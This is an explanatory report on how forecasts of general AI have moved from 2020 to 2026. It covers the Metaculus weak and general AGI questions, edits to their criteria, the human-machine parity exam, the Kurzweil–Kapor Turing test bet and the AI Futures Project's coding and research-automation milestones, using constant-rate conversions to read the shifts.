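The general AI question opened on 23 August 2020, seven months after the weak AGI question, according to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). The table below takes the weak question's criteria from Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), which reproduces the text as it stood in March 2023. The general question's criteria come from Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, which stored the page on 15 March 2026, and from Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site.

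| | Weak AGI question | General AI question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize" | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that allows text, images and audio |
| Language and knowledge | Score 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | Average 90% on a question set covering many fields of expertise |
| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics, working from images of the pages | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems, with one answer to each |
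| Action | Learn the game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions |
| Who can already do it | A typical college-educated person, easily | At least some people |

The Loebner Prize was a contest in which judges typed messages to programs and people and tried to tell which was which. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The piano would not fit through the door because it was too wide." Readers know that "it" means the piano, and that "it" would mean the door if "wide" were changed to "narrow." Montezuma's Revenge is an old Atari game that awards points so rarely that programs learning by trial and error get little guidance.

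Both questions require a "unified" system, one that can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe what it sees while playing. This requirement is meant to exclude a bundle of separate programs, each built for one test. It less clearly excludes a single language model that a lab has trained further on all four tests.

The general question's tests are harder in practice, but they don't include all of the weak question's tests. A system could assemble the Ferrari without ever having played Montezuma's Revenge. Unlike HLMI and FAOL, the two questions aren't logically linked, so the gap between their medians reflects forecasters' judgement about which tests are harder.

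Either question can resolve on a "confident credible statement" from the developers that an existing system could pass all four tests, even if nobody has run them all. If people dispute a claim about the weak question, its author and two AI experts vote. The official date is then the day someone first publicly described the system and its abilities, which may be well before the vote. A forecaster can therefore sensibly put some probability on dates that have already passed.

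### What has changed in the text

The text of both questions has changed. An old web address for the weak question on Metaculus still contains the words "artificial general intelligence", but by March 2023 the title referred to a "weakly general AI system". Early quotations of the criteria also define "an artificial general intelligence", while the 2023 copy defines an "AI system". The four tests are the same in both.

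A new title doesn't change how Metaculus would resolve the question, but it can affect people who forecast from the title alone. They would probably give a later date for "artificial general intelligence" than for "weakly general AI". If Metaculus changed the title during 2022, when the median was already falling, the new title may have added to the fall.

A condition on the SAT test could matter more. In March 2023 the criteria required that the system's training data include fewer than ten SAT exams. Read literally, this might disqualify any model trained on a large part of the web, and developers seldom disclose enough about their data to check. One undated quotation of the criteria omits the condition, so Metaculus may have dropped it later. That would have made the criteria easier to meet, and part of any later move towards earlier dates would come from the change in wording.

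The evidence of an edit to the general question is firmer. Manifold copied a version that required at least 75% in every subject, as well as 90% on average. By 15 March 2026 the 75% minimum was gone and only the average remained. A system that scored 70% in one subject and 95% in all the others would fail the older version but pass the newer one. The edit probably has little effect on the median if the robotics test is the last one systems will pass, as 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests it may be.

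The weak question also depends on a contest that no longer exists. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* reports that the organisers discontinued it after the 2019 contest, which they ran without judges. The question opened after that final contest.

Metaculus can still resolve the question, because the criterion requires only a test "of the type" that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal. Another Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), depended on the medal itself being awarded. It had five forecasters, and Metaculus resolved it as "ambiguous" in March 2025.

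Someone still has to decide what a test of that type involves, such as how long it lasts and how hard the judges try to expose the machine. Metaculus administrators have published an interpretation that draws on transcripts of past contests in which judges asked the chatbots Winograd schema questions. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* argues that this is the hardest of the four tests because it is the only one with an opponent. A chatbot that convinces casual users may fail against judges who know its habits, so a strict reading could delay resolution by years compared with a lenient one. The weak question's criteria link to a related Metaculus question, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* In a copy from December 2024, that question had closed at 60% with 791 forecasters but had not been resolved.

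These edits make the two questions slightly worse than ESPAI for comparing forecasts under the same wording. At least for the weak question, the largest changes in the forecast came before March 2023, while the four tests stayed the same.

### Medians from 2020 to 2026

The early readings come from people who recorded the community prediction at the time. The Decoder's 2023 news article, *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, compares both questions with their values about a year earlier. Leong (2022), in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, reported a sudden fall in the weak question's median, and readers replied with older values. Leong (2023), in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, covered both questions in March 2023. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives both medians for a single day, and Roser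 (2023), in *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years*, gives the general question's median a few weeks later.

| When | Weak AGI median | General AI median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | not yet open | The Decoder |
| August 2020 | 2032 | | Leong |
| November 2020 | 2032 | | Leong |
| October 2021 | 2047 | | Leong |
| Early 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 | The Decoder |
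| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | | Leong |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| November 2022 | | 2040 | Roser |
| 24 March 2023 | a little over 2 years away | about 10 years away | Leong |
| 2023, after GPT-4 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | | Metaculus |
| Early 2025 | | 4 April 2030 | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | | Metaculus |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | July 2032 | Metaculus, Metaculus |
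| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | Metaculus |
| Early November 2025 | 10 November 2027 | June 2033 | Metaculus |
| February 2026 | | 2033 | 80,000 Hours |
| 20 March 2026 | 11 April 2028 | August 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| Between July and October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | Metaculus |

The Decoder dates its older pair of values only to "about a year" before the article. They are probably from early 2022, because the six-year drop Leong reported that April must have started from about 2042.

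The last row was probably recorded closer to July than to October. In it, forecasters gave weak AGI a 25% chance of arriving before 23 September 2026, which would be odd if that date had already passed with the question still open.

The size of the shift depends heavily on the starting date. The weak question's median has moved about 22 years earlier since early 2020, but only about five years earlier since August 2020. The early 2020 median, 2050, was based on answers from roughly 20 people. Since early 2022, when values are available for both questions, the weak question's median has moved 15 years earlier and the general question's median nearly 27.

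Almost all of that movement happened before The Decoder's article. Since then, the weak question's median date has moved 20 months later, and the general question's has moved 11 months earlier.

### The fall of 2022

Most of the fall also came before ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022. Between early 2022 and 31 October, the weak median fell by about 14 years and the general median by about 17. By the time of The Decoder's article, the weak median had fallen by roughly another two years and the general median by roughly another eight.

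Roser observes that the median for Metaculus's general question moved about a decade closer in the spring of 2022, but the researchers who answered ESPAI that June and July had barely moved their HLMI forecast since 2016. The Metaculus forecasters seem to have reacted months earlier, to research papers and demonstrations that had not yet reached the public as products.

Leong attributed the April drop to several recent papers, and a reader suggested Google's PaLM language model in particular. In May, DeepMind announced Gato, a single network that could hold a conversation, play Atari games and control a robot arm. One forecaster then moved from 2034 to 2026 on the weak question. In a forum comment, the forecaster explained that the main doubt had been whether anyone would bother to combine language and game playing in one system, as Gato did. This change was partly about what labs would choose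 to build, so it need not imply an equally large change in when machines could do all human work.

It is hard to say exactly when the fall began. In the comments on another copy of Leong's 2023 post, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, readers discussed a plot of predictions on the general AGI question. The predicted date drifted later through 2021 and then fell steeply. One reader put the turning point in December 2021, before any of the papers that might obviously explain it, while another thought the data were too noisy to identify a month.

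The same readers showed how badly such a trend can mislead. On a straight line fitted to the whole history, the predicted date moved 5.5 years earlier with each calendar year and would have matched the current date on 9 October 2025. A line fitted only to the predictions since 2022 moved 16 years earlier per year and put the arrival of general AI on 31 October 2023. Both dates passed, and in late October 2025 the median prediction was June 2033.

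### Later dates without a change of mind

From December 2024 to June 2026, the median date on the weak AGI question moved 18 months later, so it remained about two years away. It was about 24 months away in December 2024, 20 in August 2025, 24 in October, 25 in March 2026 and 24 in June. Leong's 2023 title had also put weak AGI two years away.

This looks like the habit of always giving the same wait, which Alexander suspected in the ESPAI answers, but a forecaster can produce the pattern without it. Suppose she thinks that weak AGI, if it has not arrived yet, always has the same chance of arriving in the next year. If h is the constant rate of arrival, the chance that it is still missing after t years is

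S(t) = e^(−ht)

and the median wait is ln 2 / h. For a two-year median, h is about 0.35, which means a 29% chance in each coming year. After a year without weak AGI she still gives 29% for the next one, so her median is still two years away. Her date slips by a month every month and she never changes her mind.

The community's forecast for weak AGI in December 2024 was close to what a constant rate of arrival would give. A constant rate with a two-year median puts the 25% point 10 months away and the 75% point 48 months away, and the community's figures were about 9 and 58 months. The forecast's move to later dates in 2025 and early 2026 is therefore poor evidence of growing pessimism, because forecasters had given substantial probability to an early arrival that didn't happen.

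The general question is different. Its median moved more than three years later between early 2025 and October 2025. In the early-2025 forecast, a quarter of the probability lay before October 2026, so perhaps a tenth of the total fell in the months up to October 2025. Removing that tenth moves the median to the old 55% point:

0.10 + 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.55

The old forecast gave a 50% chance of AGI by April 2030 and a 75% chance by April 2038. Linear interpolation puts the 55% point, where elapsed time alone would have moved the median, in late 2031. The actual median was June 2033, so elapsed time explains about half of the move, and the rest must come from changed opinions or different forecasters. A change of opinion is plausible because FutureSearch, a forecasting company, lists several well-known individuals who also moved their forecasts later during 2025.

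The latest move is the clearest since 2023. After June 2026, the median date on the weak AGI question moved nearly ten months earlier, and the median on the general AGI question moved more than two years earlier, although the passage of time should have pushed both later. The forecast wait for weak AGI fell to between 10 and 13 months, about half its length over the previous year and a half.

A more recent median isn't necessarily more accurate. In the discussion of Leong's 2023 post, a reader listed Brier scores for Metaculus community predictions on yes-or-no questions about AI. Predictions made six months before resolution scored 0.240 on 21 questions, and those made a year before scored 0.254 on 13, about the same as always answering 50%. The samples are small and the scores don't directly measure forecasts of dates, but they give little reason to treat the community prediction as precise.

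### Joining two different questions

In April 2022, Leong wrote that Metaculus forecasters expected the first AGI in 2036. In November, Roser wrote that they expected AGI by 2040. Leong was reporting the weak question and Roser the general one. The medians of both questions fell steeply between those months, but a reader comparing the two dates could conclude that forecasts had moved four years later.

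The opposite mistake produces a more exciting result. Start with the general question in early 2022, at mid-2057, and finish with the latest value for the weak question, September 2027. Forecasts seem to have moved 30 years earlier. Part of that is the wording gap, and as with HLMI and FAOL, its size depends on when we measure it:

30 = 15 (wording gap in early 2022) + 15 (shift in the weak question)

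30 = 27 (shift in the general question) + 3 (wording gap in 2026)

The gap between the medians has shrunk at almost every step.

| When | Weak AGI | General AI | Wording gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 | about 15 years |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | about 12 years |
| 2023, after GPT-4 | January 2026 | October 2031 | 5.8 years |
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | 5.7 years |
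| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 | 4.6 years |
| Between July and October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | 3.2 years |

Anyone who corrected the latest general median with the 12-year gap of October 2022 would put weak AGI in 2018.

A third question about advanced AI had similar wording but drew different answers. It comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 and in which forecasters worked in teams for four months. The question kept the general Metaculus question's adversarial Turing test, knowledge test and programming test, but replaced its robotics test, assembling a model car, with the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Hadshar places it between the two Metaculus questions in difficulty. 80,000 Hours describes its definition as the same as Metaculus's, overlooking the missing robotics test.

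The XPT's superforecasters, people with strong records on shorter-term questions, gave a median of 2060 for an easier version of the question, and its experts gave 2046. Both dates are later than the 2040 that Metaculus forecasters gave for the full version. If only difficulty mattered, the XPT median should have fallen between Metaculus' 2028 and 2040. Treating the XPT's 2060 and a recent Metaculus median as one series would therefore combine the effect of different wording with the larger effect of asking different people.

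Even on Metaculus, forecasts for related questions aren't always consistent. In its latest listing, the median time between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI is 28.1 months. Adding that to the weak AGI median of September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the first *general* AI. But the general AI question requires a system that can build a model car, which a superintelligent system should also be able to do. Medians don't add exactly, and only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question, against about 1,900 for the general one. Still, the inconsistency is a reason not to build a timeline out of separate questions.

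### New forecasters and ageing tests

The weak question had about 20 forecasters in early 2020, 747 when The Decoder wrote about it, and about 1,800 in the latest listing, so new forecasters can move its median even if nobody changes their mind. One of Leong's readers noticed that the number had risen from 284 to 354 in the month around the April 2022 drop. If the community prediction were a simple median, it would fall from 2042 to 2036 only if half of the 354 forecasters, or 177, gave dates before 2036. If all 70 newcomers did so, only 107 of the original 284, or 38%, would need to have held that view already, which is quite possible in a group whose median was 2042. The newcomers would have to be unusually one-sided, but the extra weight on recent forecasts makes the effect easier to produce. Newcomers may have arrived because the same papers impressed them, in which case the drop is still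 some evidence of the papers' influence, but we can't use it to work out how far any individual moved. 80,000 Hours also suspects that the people who choose to answer are unusually interested in AI.

People have also come to see the tests differently, even where the wording has not changed. When the weak question opened, its introduction described general intelligence as the original, still elusive goal of AI research and offered the four tests as a way to recognise it. By April 2022, a reader of Leong's post objected that the four tasks were nearly solved and that a system could pass them all without being able to automate all human work. A year later, after Microsoft researchers had described "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, another reader asked why anyone was still forecasting weak AGI, and someone replied that the question was really about its specific criteria. Scientific American's *Each Time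 AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes the same change in how people see the Turing test, which OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed in 2025 to little notice. 80,000 Hours considers the general question too strict, because it demands robotics, but also too lenient, because a system could pass without being able to carry out long projects or reach new scientific insights. A forecaster who answered "2050" to the weak question in 2020 may have been thinking about a machine with a mind like ours, while one who answers "2027" today may mostly be considering whether a lab will train its chatbot to play a 1980s Atari game. Their answers are 23 years apart, but their expectations about when machines will be able to do every job could be much closer.

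## Metaculus questions with a fixed deadline

Forecasters on Metaculus' parity question, which Anthony opened on 1 December 2016, estimate the probability that a machine will pass a particular exam before 2040. Converting a change in that probability into a shift in years requires assuming how the chance of success is spread over time.

### The parity exam

The Metaculus question is about a two-hour exam, which forecasters are told to assume will take place before 2040. Three expert interviewers put the same questions to a machine and to three graduate students from top-25 research universities, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science. The exam may use text, images or speech, and the interviewers choose questions meant to favour the students. A disinterested third party marks the answers without knowing who gave them. The Metaculus question resolves yes if the machine outscores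 at least two of the students.

The phrase "human-machine intelligence parity" in the title suggests something broader than the exam requires. The machine needs no body and never has to work on anything for more than two hours, so it could pass while falling far short of HLMI.

Everyone may use the internet during the exam, but the students can't consult other people or the machine they are competing against. In 2016 this mostly let them look things up. Today the same rules would let a student put the questions to a different AI system, so the machine might have to beat people using one almost as good as itself. The exam may have become harder for the machine even though its wording hasn't changed. Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030*, a copy of the question with an earlier deadline, adds a rule against consulting other AI systems.

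### A thin record

The community prediction on Anthony's question was 97.5% in October 2024, from 1,386 forecasters, and had fallen to 96% by November 2025, from about 2,800. We have no later reading, so these figures don't reflect anything that happened in 2026. We also have no dated reading from 2016 to 2020, the years for which the question would be most useful.

A second Metaculus question gives indirect evidence about the missing years. In *Will AI progress surprise us by predictions of AGI jumping sharply?*, Tamay asked whether the parity forecast would ever jump suddenly. According to the terms reproduced in Manifold's *Will AI progress surprise Metaculus?*, the odds of parity, p/(1 − p), must at least triple within two months in both the community prediction and a separate "Metaculus prediction". For example, a forecast of 60% (odds of 1.5 to 1) would have to rise to at least 81.8%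 (4.5 to 1).

In October 2024 Tamay's question was still taking forecasts, and its community prediction was 80%. The parity odds had therefore probably never tripled in two months, even around the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, unless a leap went unnoticed or appeared in only one of the two predictions. The odds could still have risen a lot over a longer period. Going from 60% to 97.5% multiplies them by 26, or nearly three triplings, but forecasters had almost eight years to make that move.

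Even a complete record would need careful reading, because Metaculus has changed how it combines forecasts. In the Future of Life Institute's *The Art of Predicting with Anthony Aguirre and Andrew Critch* (2017), Metaculus co-founder Aguirre, probably the Anthony who posted the parity question, said that open questions showed a plain median. The community prediction now gives more weight to recent forecasts. If early forecasters were more doubtful and never updated their forecasts, that change alone would have raised the figure.

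### Turning a probability into a waiting time

A forecaster whose view hasn't changed should usually lower her answer to a deadline question as the deadline approaches. If she expects a constant rate of arrival, which makes her median on a date question slip by a month every month, her percentage on a deadline question falls, because fewer years remain in which the machine could arrive:

P = 1 − exp(−h × years left)

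Here h is the constant yearly rate. The median wait is again ln 2 / h, so we can calculate it directly from the forecast:

median wait = years left × ln 2 / (−ln(1 − P))

We have no early reading, so we have to invent a starting point. Suppose the forecast was 60% in December 2016, with 23.1 years left until the deadline. That implies a constant rate of about 0.04 per year and a median wait of 17.5 years, which would have put the 50% date in 2034. In November 2025, with 14.1 years left, the same rate gives a forecast of only 43%.

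The actual forecast was 96%, which gives a yearly rate of about 0.23 and a median wait of three years. On these assumptions, the yearly rate rose almost sixfold, and the 50% date moved about five and a half years earlier, from spring 2034 to the end of 2028. The change is larger than the rise from 60% to 96% suggests, because someone with an unchanged view would have dropped to 43%.

The size of the shift depends on the invented starting point, but its direction hardly does.

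| Assumed forecast, December 2016 | Median wait at that rate | Forecast at the same rate, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 31 years | 27% |
| 60% | 17 years | 43% |
| 80% | 10 years | 63% |
| 90% | 7 years | 76% |

Assuming a constant rate, the forecast would have had to start at 99.5% to fall to 96% by November 2025 without any change of view. The typical forecaster is unlikely to have been that sure in 2016.

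The same arithmetic explains most of the small drop after October 2024. The 97.5% forecast implied a wait of 2.9 years, and at an unchanged rate it would have fallen to 96.7% by November 2025. The site displayed a rounded 96%, which could be anything from 95.5% to 96.5%, so the drop isn't evidence that forecasters had become noticeably more doubtful.

### When the yearly rate isn't constant

The conversion can fail badly, as it does for the 2016 ESPAI answers, which include both a probability for 2040 and a 50% year. In the reanalysis by Zhang and colleagues, researchers gave HLMI a 22% chance by 2040. A constant rate would put their 50% year at 2083, but their answers put it at 2058. The constant-rate date is 25 years too late because the researchers expected little chance of HLMI in the first decade and much more later.

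Assuming a constant rate can also exaggerate a shift. Among the 49 researchers who answered again in 2019, the combined chance of HLMI by 2040 fell from 15% to 8%. With constant rates, that drop would move their 50% year about 75 years later, but the curves fitted to their answers moved it 14 years later.

The parity forecast is less exposed to this problem, because at 96% the median must come before the deadline, whatever the shape of the curve. But it could still fall anywhere in a wide range of 14 years. If forecasters thought no machine could pass until 2030 and expected a constant rate after that, the same 96% would put the median a little over six years away instead of three. If most of them thought an existing system could already pass, the median wait would be zero.

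Whatever rate is assumed, learning only that no machine has passed yet can't raise the probability for 2040. If the forecast was below 96% in 2016, something other than the passage of time raised it, such as new evidence about AI or the arrival of more confident forecasters.

### The ceiling

As the forecast gets closer to 100%, each additional percentage point removes a larger share of the remaining doubt but takes fewer years off the implied wait. The table converts several possible forecasts for November 2025, again assuming a constant rate.

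| Forecast | Implied median wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 14.1 years |
| 60% | 10.7 years |
| 80% | 6.1 years |
| 90% | 4.2 years |
| 96% | 3.0 years |
| 98% | 2.5 years |
| 99% | 2.1 years |

A rise from 50% to 60% shortens the wait by more than three years, while a rise from 96% to 98% shortens it by six months. To report that the wait had halved from three years to one and a half, the community would have to raise its forecast from 96% to 99.84%. Few people can tell those two levels of confidence apart, and a display in whole percentages would round 99.84% to 100%.

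*Are We Surprised by AI Milestones?*, an essay written for a Metaculus contest, gives an example from protein folding. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had scored 87 on a standard accuracy measure, and Metaculus had a question on whether any program would reach 90 by 2031. Forecasters were almost certain that one would. The essay counts this as a case in which rapid progress could no longer surprise them.

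Some of the remaining doubt may also be unrelated to the speed of AI. Forecasters might allow for a catastrophe that stops research, or for a dispute over how Metaculus resolves the question. If such doubts account for three of the four percentage points between the forecast and 100%, the median wait is about 2.2 years instead of 3. Further progress in AI could then raise the forecast by only one point.

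Using odds instead of percentages, as Tamay did, removes the scale's ceiling, but equal steps still don't represent equal numbers of years. With 14.1 years left before the deadline, tripling the odds from 1:1 to 3:1 halves the implied wait, shortening it by seven years. Tripling them from 24:1 (96%) to 72:1 shortens it by only about nine months.

The mean has more room to move than the median. In October 2024, the median on Anthony's question was 97.5% and the mean was 83.2%. If both figures give every forecast the same weight, the less confident half of forecasters must have averaged about two-thirds. Their forecasts could still rise a long way without changing the median. Converting the mean to a wait gives nearly six years, while converting the median gives less than three.

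Overconfidence would have a similar effect. Aguirre told the Future of Life Institute in 2017 that events that people gave a 95% chance typically happened about 80% of the time. If the 96% forecast needed the same correction, the implied wait would double to about six years. But Aguirre was describing individual predictions on all kinds of subjects, and a median of many people's forecasts may be better calibrated.

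### The same exam with a 2030 deadline

A question with an earlier deadline can show changes in forecasts that the 2040 question no longer shows. Manifold's version, with a 2030 deadline, is traded with play money, and its market price serves as the probability. That price was 74% in May 2026, so it could still rise considerably.

Forecasts for two deadlines also show whether the yearly chance of a first pass is expected to change over time. If that chance were constant, the November 2025 forecast of 96% by 2040 would imply 61% by 2030. If one group had given both 74% by 2030 and 96% by 2040 that month, its yearly chance would have been about 28% until 2030 and 17% afterwards. Such a group would expect a pass soon, and would take a failure by 2030 as a sign that something was holding machines back.

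We can't draw that conclusion because the two forecasts come from different people under different rules. Manifold's version resolves yes if a machine passes before 2030, and no if a leading system fails an exam held in 2029. If neither happens, the market's creator resolves it to their estimate of the chance that an existing system could pass. The 74% price may therefore partly reflect guesses about the creator's opinion. Manifold's version also leaves out the requirement to outscore two of the three students, so it doesn't define a pass.

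The market is also small. Manifold showed 74% in both April 2025 and May 2026, with the same 32 traders and about the same total amount traded. If active traders had kept the price there for those 13 months, that would be evidence of a shift, because an unchanged yearly rate would have lowered the price to about 65%. But almost nobody seems to have traded in between, and the price doesn't move unless someone trades.

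A question with an early deadline can also close too soon, as the Metaculus essay shows with an example from poker. In 2016 the site asked whether a program would win at poker with three or more players by a fixed date. The forecast ended near 50%, and the question resolved no. The breakthrough came two years later, but nobody had reopened the question with a new deadline, so the site had no current forecast to compare with the result. A question asking when a program would win could have stayed open until then.

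### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

The terms of another deadline question predate Metaculus. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules of a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, who predicted that none would. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet, and the winner chooses a charity to receive the money. Judges interview the participants and then vote, in a session of at least three trials.

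*How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) shows why the fixed rules matter in the $20,000 bet between Kurzweil and Kapor. Some people claimed in 2014 that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, but the test was not the one the two men had agreed on. Kurzweil found the program lacking, although a genuine pass would have won him the bet. He expected a long period of dubious claims before a real one.

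The bet records which side each man took but gives no probability. Barnett (2020) put the question to Metaculus forecasters in May of that year, in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and in October 2025 the community prediction was 85%. We don't have the community prediction from 2020. But if forecasters had assumed a constant yearly chance of an AI passing the test, given that none had yet, and hadn't changed their view, they would have had to start at nearly 99% to be at 85% in October 2025. They have therefore probably shifted toward earlier dates on this question as well.

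The 85% forecast implies a median date in the spring of 2027. Metaculus also had a date question about a "long, informed, adversarial Turing test", and its median that month was 10 May 2029. Interpolating that forecast gives about a 54% chance before 2030. The gap between 54% and 85% doesn't come from the constant-rate assumption, because both are probabilities for the same deadline. Either forecasters thought the test in the date question was harder, or the 174 people who had answered it by September differed in outlook from the 525 who had answered the question about the bet.

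Forecasters on Manifold and Metaculus also disagree about the bet. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60% in July 2025, about 25 points below the Metaculus forecast three months later. On the parity exam, however, Manifold's probability for 2030 was 13 points higher than the figure implied by Metaculus.

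## The same forecasters asked again about the same milestone

New people join Metaculus questions all the time, and ESPAI's organisers draw a new sample for each round, so either forecast can move without anyone changing their mind. Asking the same people the same question again rules this out. It also reduces random error. Someone who gives a late date in one round will probably give a late date in the next, and that lasting difference cancels when we subtract one answer from the other. The variance of the average change is

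2σ²(1 − ρ) / n

where n is the number of people, σ is the spread of answers in each round and ρ is the correlation between a person's two answers. For two separate samples, ρ is zero. If ρ is 0.8, a hundred people who answer twice measure a shift as precisely as two separate samples of 500.

The drawback is that such groups are usually small and unusual. The 49 researchers recontacted in 2019 were too few to settle whether their group's forecasts had changed. People who keep answering questions about AGI may also react to news differently from everyone else. A forecaster who has published a date may keep it for longer than the evidence justifies, to protect her reputation, and then change it by many years at once. The record would then show a real change in her view, but later than it occurred.

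### The AI Futures Project's two milestones

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a future in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, now publishes regular forecasts with Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead at the AI Futures Project. They prefer narrow milestones to the term AGI, and the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets out two that are relevant here.

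- **Automated Coder (AC):** an AI that can replace an AGI company's entire coding staff. The company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** an AI that can do the same for AI research. The company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

Both definitions compare AI working alone with people working alone. A company could reach AC and still keep its engineers, because engineers and AI together might do better than either alone. SAR also requires what the project calls research taste, the judgement to choose good experiments and learn from them. In the project's model, an SAR must also qualify as an AC, so SAR can't arrive before AC.

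### Medians during 2026

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave new AC medians for two of the three forecasters. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) revised the figures again in August and included Halstead's first forecast. The last row is an inference from the November SAR forecasts.

| AC median as of | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
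|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November 2026 (implied) | end of 2027 or earlier | end of 2027 or earlier | end of 2027 or earlier |

Between January and August, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians each moved about two years earlier. In August, the three forecasters disagreed mainly about how long AC might take if it didn't come soon. Their 10% dates all fell between January and June 2027, while their 90% dates were April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2050 for Halstead and October 2070 for Lifland.

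In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) focused on SAR in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, and all of them forecast that it would likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development substantially. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected SAR soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All three SAR medians therefore moved at least a year earlier in less than three months.

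Because an SAR must also be an AC, the AC medians can't be later than the end of 2027 either. So Lifland's moved after August by at least two years, and Halstead's by at least one, both toward earlier dates. Kokotajlo's was already November 2027, so we can't tell from the SAR forecast whether it changed.

### Evidence, modelling and a changed condition

These forecasts depend on a mathematical model, so a date can move because AI progressed unexpectedly or because the forecasters rebuilt the model. The December 2025 change came mostly from rebuilding the model. With Lifland's parameters, the AI Futures Project's old model gave January 2027 for full coding automation, and its replacement gave December 2031. About two of those five years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding, which was partly a bug fix. Revised parameters, the computing needed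 for experiments, and slower projected growth in computing power and staff each added about a year. Only 0.6 years came from AI progressing more slowly than the old model had projected.

Lifland's own forecast moved by about two years, much less than the model's, because Lifland had distrusted the old model and already added time for possible mistakes.

The April revision was based more on evidence. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long the software tasks that a model can complete would take a skilled person. New models had continued a fast trend on this measure, and the trend was steeper on a new version of METR's test. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5.

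Kokotajlo also lowered the test score assumed to correspond to AC, though the definition of AC stayed the same. AC had seemed to require an AI that succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years, and Kokotajlo reduced this to one year after seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On a steady trend, the reduction removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at Kokotajlo's new rate, which is roughly a third of the year and a half by which Kokotajlo's date moved. Lifland's date moved at least as far, apparently without this change, so the direction of the shift doesn't depend on it.

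In August the forecasters added other ways to estimate when AC will arrive. Their favourite uses coding uplift, U, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They assume that U − 1 doubles at a steady rate, with a doubling time of d:

time until AC = d × log₂((U at AC − 1) / (U today − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 today and 20 at AC, with a doubling time of five months. This gives 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which puts AC in May 2028. The date depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody knows well. A survey of Anthropic's employees gave an average of 4, which would bring AC forward to autumn 2027. METR's own study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought those figures were too low. An uplift of 1.2 would delay AC until spring 2029.

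The forecasters also changed what they were forecasting. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that they had never settled whether to allow for governments or companies slowing AI down, and that some had assumed no slowdown while the project's documents implied otherwise. From August, all the forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible.

That clarification could matter as much as the evidence. Suppose a forecaster had given a 20% chance that a slowdown would delay AC for decades. Her overall probability would reach 50% only when her no-slowdown forecast reached 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). A straight line between Kokotajlo's August dates for 50% and 90% reaches 62.5% nine months after the median. Kokotajlo's median moved only seven or eight months between April and August, so no longer allowing for a slowdown could account for a move of that size. We don't know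 which of the three forecasters had been allowing for one.

Some of the August change came from checking old predictions against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July, with more data, they put it at 75%, which led Kokotajlo to move the AC date one month earlier.

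### The METR report and the November revision

METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic from the inside and published its findings on 5 November. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI's contribution alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

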